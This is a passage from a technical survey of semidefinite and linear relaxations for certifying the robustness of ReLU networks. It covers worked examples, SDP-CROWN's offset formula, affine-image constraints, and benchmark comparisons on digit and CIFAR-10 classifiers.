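Azuma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four inputs in [−1, 1] and four neurons that receive

y₁ = x₁/2 + x₂, y₂ = −x₁/2 + x₃, y₃ = x₄, y₄ = x₂ + 2.

The objective is z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄. Neuron 4 is always active, so x₂ + 2 replaces z₄. Neurons 1 and 2 share x₁ and have the private inputs x₂ and x₃. Neuron 3 shares no inputs with them. For both neurons 1 and 2, the private input changes the neuron's value by up to 1 in either direction and the shared input changes it by only up to ½, so the edge between them is regular.

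Neuron 3 contributes at most 0. For the pair, the best private inputs are x₂ = x₃ = 1, which give 4.5 at x₁ = −1 and 3.5 at x₁ = 1. Adding the constant 2 gives a true maximum of 6.5, at the input (−1, 1, 1, −1).

The triangle LP gives 7. Its chord for neuron 1 spans the whole interval [−1.5, 1.5] and allows an output of 1 at this input, although the neuron receives and outputs 0.5. The LP over the two ends of x₁ uses the shorter interval [−1.5, 0.5] when x₁ = −1, and the chord over that interval is exact at 0.5.

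| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| True maximum | 6.5 |
| LP over the two ends of x₁ | 6.5 |
| Order-2 relaxation (numerical) | 6.5 |
| Plain SDP, stable neuron removed | 6.509 |
| Triangle LP | 7 |

The certificate for the pair has five variables, so its largest matrix has 21 rows. Azuma and colleagues computed it with a standard solver, which matched the coefficients to within 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The certificate improves on the plain SDP by only 0.009, because the plain SDP was already close to exact. Almost all of the LP's error came from treating x₁ as free when computing the chord.

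### Problems that no order solves exactly

For isolated neurons, the theorem applies the 2025 one-neuron result too broadly, to every linear objective over a box, including objectives that contain the neuron's inputs separately. A counterexample is the objective discussed earlier, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − x₂ on [−1, 1]², whose true maximum is 1.

Let a = 1 − x₁ and b = 1 + x₂ be the distances from two sides of the box. The gap between 1 and the objective is the smaller of a and b. This gap is zero at the corner a = b = 0, so near the corner any certificate must reduce to a combination of a, b, the output z and the negative part v, with fixed nonnegative weights.

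1. When b > a, the neuron is active, with z = b − a and v = 0. The combination has to equal a, which forces the weights of b and z to be 0 and the weight of a to be 1.
2. When a > b, the neuron is inactive, with z = 0 and v = a − b. The combination has to equal b, which forces the weight of a to be 0.

The two requirements contradict each other, so no certificate of any order proves the bound 1. At every order, some certificate attains the best provable bound, which is therefore always above 1 but approaches 1 as the order grows. The order-2 guarantee for isolated neurons therefore needs a restriction on the objective, such as the one the theorem places on pairs.

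The proof for pairs cites the same one-neuron result. The contradiction at the corner does not arise for pairs, because regularity keeps each neuron away from its switching point wherever one of the hull's upper inequalities is exact. But the claim that order 2 is always enough still needs an argument that does not depend on the broad version of the one-neuron result. The numerical certificate supports the claim for one example.

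### Networks outside the conditions

The theorem does not cover the two-neuron network with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, even though its graph is a single edge and therefore a matching. The weight vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are linearly independent, so the shared rank is 2. Regularity also fails because neither neuron has a private input.

Every order of the relaxation also gives a bound above the true maximum of 2 on this network. Near the input (1, 1), the output is below 2 by a + min(a, b), where now a = 1 − x₁ and b = 1 − x₂, and the argument for the single neuron applies with small changes.

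In a fully connected network, almost every neuron has a nonzero weight on every input. Any two unstable neurons then share all their inputs and have no private ones, so the theorem applies only if at most one neuron is unstable. Neurons in a convolutional layer use small patches of the image, but neighbouring patches overlap, so a matching requires very few unstable neurons.

Azuma and colleagues leave open the cases in which a neuron shares inputs with two or more other neurons, the graph contains cycles, or the shared rank is at least 2.

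## Euclidean-norm perturbations and fast bounds derived from SDPs (2023–2026)

An ℓ2 perturbation has a limited total length, so a large change in one input leaves less room for changes in the others. An SDP expresses this coupling with a single constraint on the sum of the squared lengths of the input vectors. Linear methods that relax neurons one at a time lose most of the coupling because they give each neuron its own interval, and the intervals together form a box. The SDP's advantage is therefore clearest for ℓ2 perturbations, and recent methods keep much of it at close to the speed of bound propagation.

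### The box around the ball

Bound propagation replaces every ReLU with a linear function and works backwards through the network until it has a bound of the form

objective ≤ g · x + h,

with a slope g for each input and a constant offset h. On a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, the right side is at most g · x̂ + ρ|g| + h, where |g| is the length of g. The slope term thus uses the ball exactly. The offset doesn't, because the linear functions have to hold on the whole box of neuron intervals. For a single layer ReLU(x) with n inputs, this is the box around the ball, whose corners lie √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, they lie 28 times as far out.

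For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc, the chords gave an upper bound of 1.707, while the SDP gave the true maximum of √2 ≈ 1.414. The chords add up to

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The difference between the left side and (x₁ + x₂)/2 is (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. This difference reaches 1 only at the corners of the square and is at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 on the disc, so an offset of 0.707 is enough there. Since (x₁ + x₂)/2 is also at most 0.707 on the disc, the bound falls from 1.707 to the exact value, 1.414.

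With n inputs instead of two, the offset falls by a factor of √n, from n/2 to √n/2. The final bound improves by a smaller factor because the slope term is √n/2 in both cases.

### The SDP in low-rank form

*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) makes the SDP practical for small networks by limiting the number of coordinates of its Gram vectors. With r coordinates per vector, a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons needs about 984r numbers, compared with about 486,000 distinct entries in the full matrix. As in Zhang's rank-2 search, a local solver may stop at a poor minimum, so the algorithm includes a safeguard.

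1. Solve the problem for a small r, at least 2, with a local solver. The solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint.
2. Insert the multipliers into the dual of the SDP. This gives a valid bound after a penalty for the most negative eigenvalue of the dual matrix, as in the solver of Dathathri and colleagues.
3. If that eigenvalue is close enough to zero, stop. Otherwise, its eigenvector shows how to improve the solution by giving every Gram vector one more coordinate. Increase r by 1 and repeat.

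In their experience, an r of at most 10 was always enough to shrink the gap between solution and bound to 10⁻⁸. A guarantee can require r on the order of the square root of the number of variables, and it assumes the solver does not stall at a point where a neuron's input is exactly zero.

The optimum of the restricted problem is at least as tight as the SDP, as Chiu and Zhang say, and for r = 1 the restricted problem is the original verification problem. But the certificate comes from the dual, which is the same for every r, so it can never be tighter than the ordinary SDP bound, and their results therefore measure the tightness of the SDP.

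They tested three digit classifiers from the study by Salman and colleagues, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000. The second SDP column and the triangle LP both use the tightest layer bounds that LPs can give.

| Training | ℓ2 radius | Upper limit from attack | SDP without layer bounds | SDP with layer bounds | α,β-CROWN | Triangle LP |
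|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 1.0 | 774 | 757 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| Attacked images | 1.5 | 471 | 392 | 411 | 248 | 11 |
| LP bound | 1.0 | 755 | 708 | 730 | 641 | 411 |
| LP bound | 1.5 | 505 | 350 | 391 | 316 | 23 |
| Normal | 0.3 | 916 | 866 | 911 | 797 | 728 |
| Normal | 0.7 | 485 | 187 | 381 | 124 | 37 |

The rows for the network trained on an LP bound differ most from the ℓ∞ results. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, Salman and colleagues had found the LP within three percentage points of the true value on such networks, so an SDP could improve on it very little. Under ℓ2 perturbations of length 1.5, the LP certifies 23 images and the SDP certifies 391.

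The two SDP columns are also relevant to the disagreement about layer bounds. Adding these bounds verifies 5 to 19 more images on the network trained on attacked images, and doubles the number verified on the normally trained network at radius 0.7. How much they help an SDP therefore depends on training as well as depth.

The SDP with layer bounds took 38 to 218 seconds per image, and the LP took 8 to 20 seconds. α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 300 seconds. All methods ran on a laptop, which may have slowed α,β-CROWN more than the others because its branch and bound is designed for large graphics processors.

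### SDP-CROWN's formula for the offset

The low-rank method still takes too long for large convolutional networks. *SDP-CROWN* keeps bound propagation and uses an SDP only to compute a better offset. Its Theorem 4.1 covers one layer of ReLUs whose inputs x lie in a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ. Written for maximisation with output weights c, it states that for any slope g and any λ > 0,

c · ReLU(x) ≤ g · x + h, with

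h = ½ [λ(ρ² − |x̂|²) + ∑φᵢ²/λ], φᵢ = max(cᵢ − gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, 0).

The formula follows from the split of each neuron into its output z and negative part v.

1. Since x = z − v, the offset has to cover c · z − g · x, which is the sum of (cᵢ − gᵢ)zᵢ + gᵢvᵢ over the neurons.
2. Since zᵢvᵢ = 0, xᵢ² equals zᵢ² + vᵢ². The ball constraint |x − x̂|² ≤ ρ² is therefore also a sum with a separate term for each neuron. Multiplying its slack by λ/2 and adding the result to the objective can only raise the objective.
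3. The total now splits into one small problem per neuron. Either zᵢ or vᵢ is zero, and the other has an objective of the form at − λt²/2 with t ≥ 0, whose maximum is max(a, 0)²/(2λ). Taking the larger of the two cases gives φᵢ²/(2λ).

*SDP-CROWN* derives the same formula from an SDP with a 3 × 3 matrix of the products of 1, z and v for each neuron. Products of different neurons are unnecessary because the ball constraint contains only squares. Only the multiplier λ couples the neurons, so the method adds one parameter per layer, which a verifier can optimise by gradient steps along with the parameters of α-CROWN.

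For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = ρ times the Euclidean length of φ. The paper proves that no smaller offset is valid for the same slope. In the disc example, φ = (½, ½), and h is again 0.707. α-CROWN's offset is ρ times the sum of the φᵢ, so it is at most √n times as large as h. The ratio is √n only if all φᵢ are equal, and it is 1 if only one neuron has a positive output weight.

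The √n in the paper's abstract is therefore an upper limit on the gain, and it applies to the offset of one ReLU layer with a ball centred at zero. One passage describes it as a minimum, but the proof does not support that. For other centres and deeper networks, the evidence is experimental.

In a deeper network, the method also needs a ball around the values entering each hidden layer, and it finds the radius by multiplying the input radius by the operator norm ‖W‖ of every weight matrix on the way. A worked example in the paper has two hidden layers, and the output to be bounded is equivalent to |x₁ − x₂| on a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). Bound propagation gives an upper bound of 2, and SDP-CROWN gives √2, the true maximum. But bound propagation gives 2 because the example uses interval arithmetic for the layer bounds. If bound propagation computes those bounds over the disc, the second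 layer's inputs lie between −√2 and √2, and the chords also give √2. The example therefore shows the benefit of better layer bounds more than that of the new offset.

### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the Euclidean distance between two inputs. The product of the operator norms of its weight matrices is an upper bound on this constant. This bound gives the simplest ℓ2 certificate, because an input perturbation of length ρ can move the output by at most ρ times the bound.

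The authors of the 2025 paper retrained all their test networks with a penalty that keeps this limit near 1, and tested 200 images per network. Their largest network, ConvLarge, classifies CIFAR-10 images and has about 65,000 neurons. At an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, an attack showed that at most 72.5% of images were both correctly classified and robust. The verifiers reached these shares:

| Method | Verified | Seconds per image |
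|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 |
| β-CROWN (branch and bound) | 5.0% | 289 |
| BICCOS (branch and bound with cutting planes) | 6.0% | 282 |
| Product of operator norms | 47.5% | 1.2 in total, to compute the norms once |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 |

The formula in the fourth row ignores the ReLUs, yet it verifies about eight times as many images as the best linear method because training made the operator norms small. SDP-CROWN improves on that formula by 16 percentage points here, but by only 2.5 on a large convolutional digit classifier.

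On the one small network in the test, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of images, compared with 36% to 41% for the branch-and-bound methods and 53% for the low-rank SDP. It took 2.5 seconds per image, while the low-rank SDP took about 18 minutes. The SDP-derived offset thus recovers only part of the full SDP's advantage, and its main benefit is that it runs on networks where the full SDP doesn't.

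The penalty on the Lipschitz constant also reduces accuracy. The three networks tested on digits correctly classify 79% to 89.5% of clean images, while similar convolutional networks without the penalty reach 98.5%.

### Two sources of looseness

On networks without such a penalty, the 2025 method gives much weaker bounds. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to what they call geometric loss and functional loss.

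Geometric loss arises when the verifier encloses a layer's possible input values in a larger, simpler set. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another that is aligned with the axes, which can be much too wide in directions where the true set is narrow. It can be too wide by a factor of up to the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the suitably rescaled weight matrix.

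For example, take 91 inputs in the unit ball and 100 neurons without biases. Ten of the neurons receive x₁, and each of the other 90 receives a different one of the remaining inputs. The objective, the sum of the 100 outputs, has a true maximum of √(10² + 90) ≈ 13.8. The operator norm of the weight matrix is √10, so SDP-CROWN encloses the neurons' inputs in a ball of radius 3.16, although each of them stays between −1 and 1. This gives a bound of 22.7. Intersecting the ball with the box given by these ranges does not help, because the ball allows all 100 neurons to receive 0.316 at once, well inside the box. α-CROWN, which uses only the box, gives 56.9.

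SDP-CROWN loses some tightness because it improves only the offset and keeps the slope g that α-CROWN computes for the box. For example, let (x₁, x₂) lie in a disc of radius 2 around (−1, −1), and maximise ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The true maximum is 1, at (1, −1). Each input ranges over [−3, 1], so both chords have slope ¼, and together they give an upper bound of 1.707. With the same slope, Theorem 4.1 lowers the bound to 1.457, and the smallest valid offset would still give 1.414. With a slope of zero and λ = ½, the theorem's formula gives exactly 1. *SDP-CROWN* mentions that a verifier could optimise the slope freely, but its main method does not.

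### Affine-image constraints

The affine-image version of SDP-CROWN removes the functional loss in this example by optimising the slope together with the other parameters. To reduce geometric loss, it keeps the equation y = Wx between a layer's inputs x and the values y entering its neurons, instead of only enclosing y in an aligned ellipsoid. For an ℓ2 ball of network inputs, this exactly describes the values entering the first layer's neurons.

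The argument behind the new offset extends the one for Theorem 4.1. Assume a ball of radius 1 around zero and no biases, and give every neuron j its own multiplier λⱼ. The same steps lead to

c · z − g · y ≤ ½ ∑φⱼ²/λⱼ + ½ ∑λⱼyⱼ².

Since y = Wx, the last sum equals xᵀMx with M = Wᵀ diag(λ) W, where diag(λ) is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. On the unit ball, this sum is at most the largest eigenvalue of M. Using that eigenvalue directly amounts to a semidefinite constraint on a dense matrix, which takes too long to enforce at every optimisation step. The 2025 method in effect replaces the eigenvalue with ‖W‖² times the largest λⱼ. Then lowering any single λⱼ gains nothing, so one λ for the whole layer is enough.

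Chiu and colleagues replace the eigenvalue with a scaled row sum. For any positive numbers lᵢ, the largest eigenvalue of M is at most the largest value, over all rows i, of

Mᵢᵢ + ∑ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|, with the sum over all j other than i.

This is Gershgorin's theorem applied to a rescaled matrix, and its condition is called scaled diagonal dominance. For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the unscaled row sums give a bound of 5, while the best scaling gives 4.303, the largest eigenvalue. The best scaling is exact when no entry of M is negative. When the signs are mixed, the row sums don't account for cancellation, so the bound can exceed the largest eigenvalue even with the best scaling.

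In the example with 100 neurons, M is diagonal, so using row sums does not loosen the bound. The verifier can make all diagonal entries equal by giving the ten neurons that share x₁ a multiplier one tenth as large as the others'. The offset then falls from 15.8 to 6.9, and the bound becomes 13.8, the true value.

Convolutional layers suit this method because Mᵢⱼ is zero unless inputs i and j appear together in some convolution window. With 4 × 4 windows on a digit image, each pixel shares a window with at most 49 of the 784 pixels, including itself. The implementation computes only the entries that can be nonzero. The full theorem also allows other centres and adds the interval and ellipsoid constraints, each with its own multipliers.

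Chiu and colleagues also use the new bound in β-CROWN's branch and bound. They fix the multipliers of the affine-image term at the values found for the original problem, so they need to compute the most demanding part of the bound only once.

### Results on networks without a Lipschitz penalty

The 2026 tests cover the nine networks from 2025 and five convolutional networks, trained without a Lipschitz penalty, from earlier verification studies. The table shows those five and two of the nine. Verified shares are percentages of test images, and the Lipschitz column gives the product of the operator norms.

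| Network | Lipschitz limit | ℓ2 radius | Upper limit from attack | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 100 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Digits, normal training | 1,132 | 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
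| Digits, attacked images | 514 | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 325 | 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 632 | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 446 | 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

On the last five networks, the product of operator norms verifies nothing. A limit of 1,132 allows an input change of length 0.15 to grow to length 170 at the output, so propagating a ball this way gives almost no information about the output. The affine-image method verifies 17 to 57.5 points more than the best earlier method on these networks, and 27 to 63.5 points more with branch and bound.

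The first range is the better measure of the new relaxation. In the second, the best earlier method is often the 2025 SDP-CROWN, which ran without branch and bound, so part of the gain comes from splitting neurons. The tests did not measure how the 2025 bound would perform with splitting. The comparison with BICCOS is more balanced because both methods split neurons with the same 150-second limit. The new method verifies 28.5 to 93 points more than BICCOS on the five networks.

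The remaining gap to the limit set by the attack is small on the digit classifier trained on attacked images and 11 to 14.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks. In these experiments, the affine-image constraint applies only to the first layer. Chiu and colleagues list two limitations of the method, which are that later layers inherit any error in the earlier enclosures and that it is restricted to ReLU networks.

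On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method gains 2 to 11.5 points over the 2025 one without branch and bound. Both methods used the same propagated ball, so the gain comes from the free slope, not from the affine image. On other networks, measurements of the average bound show that the slope, the affine image and the scaling each tighten it further. Without branch and bound, the new method took 21 to 25 seconds per image on the unregularised CIFAR-10 networks, about three times as long as the 2025 version.

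The two papers give different attack limits for the small digit classifier in the first row at the same radius. The 2025 paper gives 54% and reports that the low-rank SDP verified 53%, while the 2026 paper gives 50.5%. If the test images were the same, a stronger attack must have broken some inputs that the low-rank SDP had certified, so some of those certificates were wrong, perhaps because of rounding errors. Different test images would also explain the discrepancy.

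### Who has tested these methods

All the ℓ2 results above come from one group, which also chose the networks and radii. Richard Zhang, who also wrote the 2020 analysis of exactness, and Hong-Ming Chiu co-wrote all three papers, and Huan Zhang joined them for the last two. Huan Zhang also helped develop α-CROWN and β-CROWN, so the group probably configured its main linear competitors well.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ℓ∞ perturbations. It starts from the triangle LP and adds variables for selected products of two inputs or activations. Each selected pair must satisfy a 2 × 2 semidefinite constraint, which fast solvers can handle as a second-order cone constraint, and no constraint covers the whole matrix. Scaled diagonal dominance is closely related, because a matrix that satisfies it is a sum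 of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two variables.

With the same linear constraints, the resulting bound lies between the LP and SDP bounds. Maleki and colleagues report that it certifies more images than the LP and is competitive with α,β-CROWN. They also run several verifiers from fastest to slowest, using the slower ones only for wrong classes that the faster ones have not ruled out. On fully connected digit classifiers, this matched the SDP's certified accuracy and cut the average time by up to 86%. They cite SDP-CROWN but formulate their verification problem for ℓ∞ boxes, so their results do not check its ℓ2 figures.
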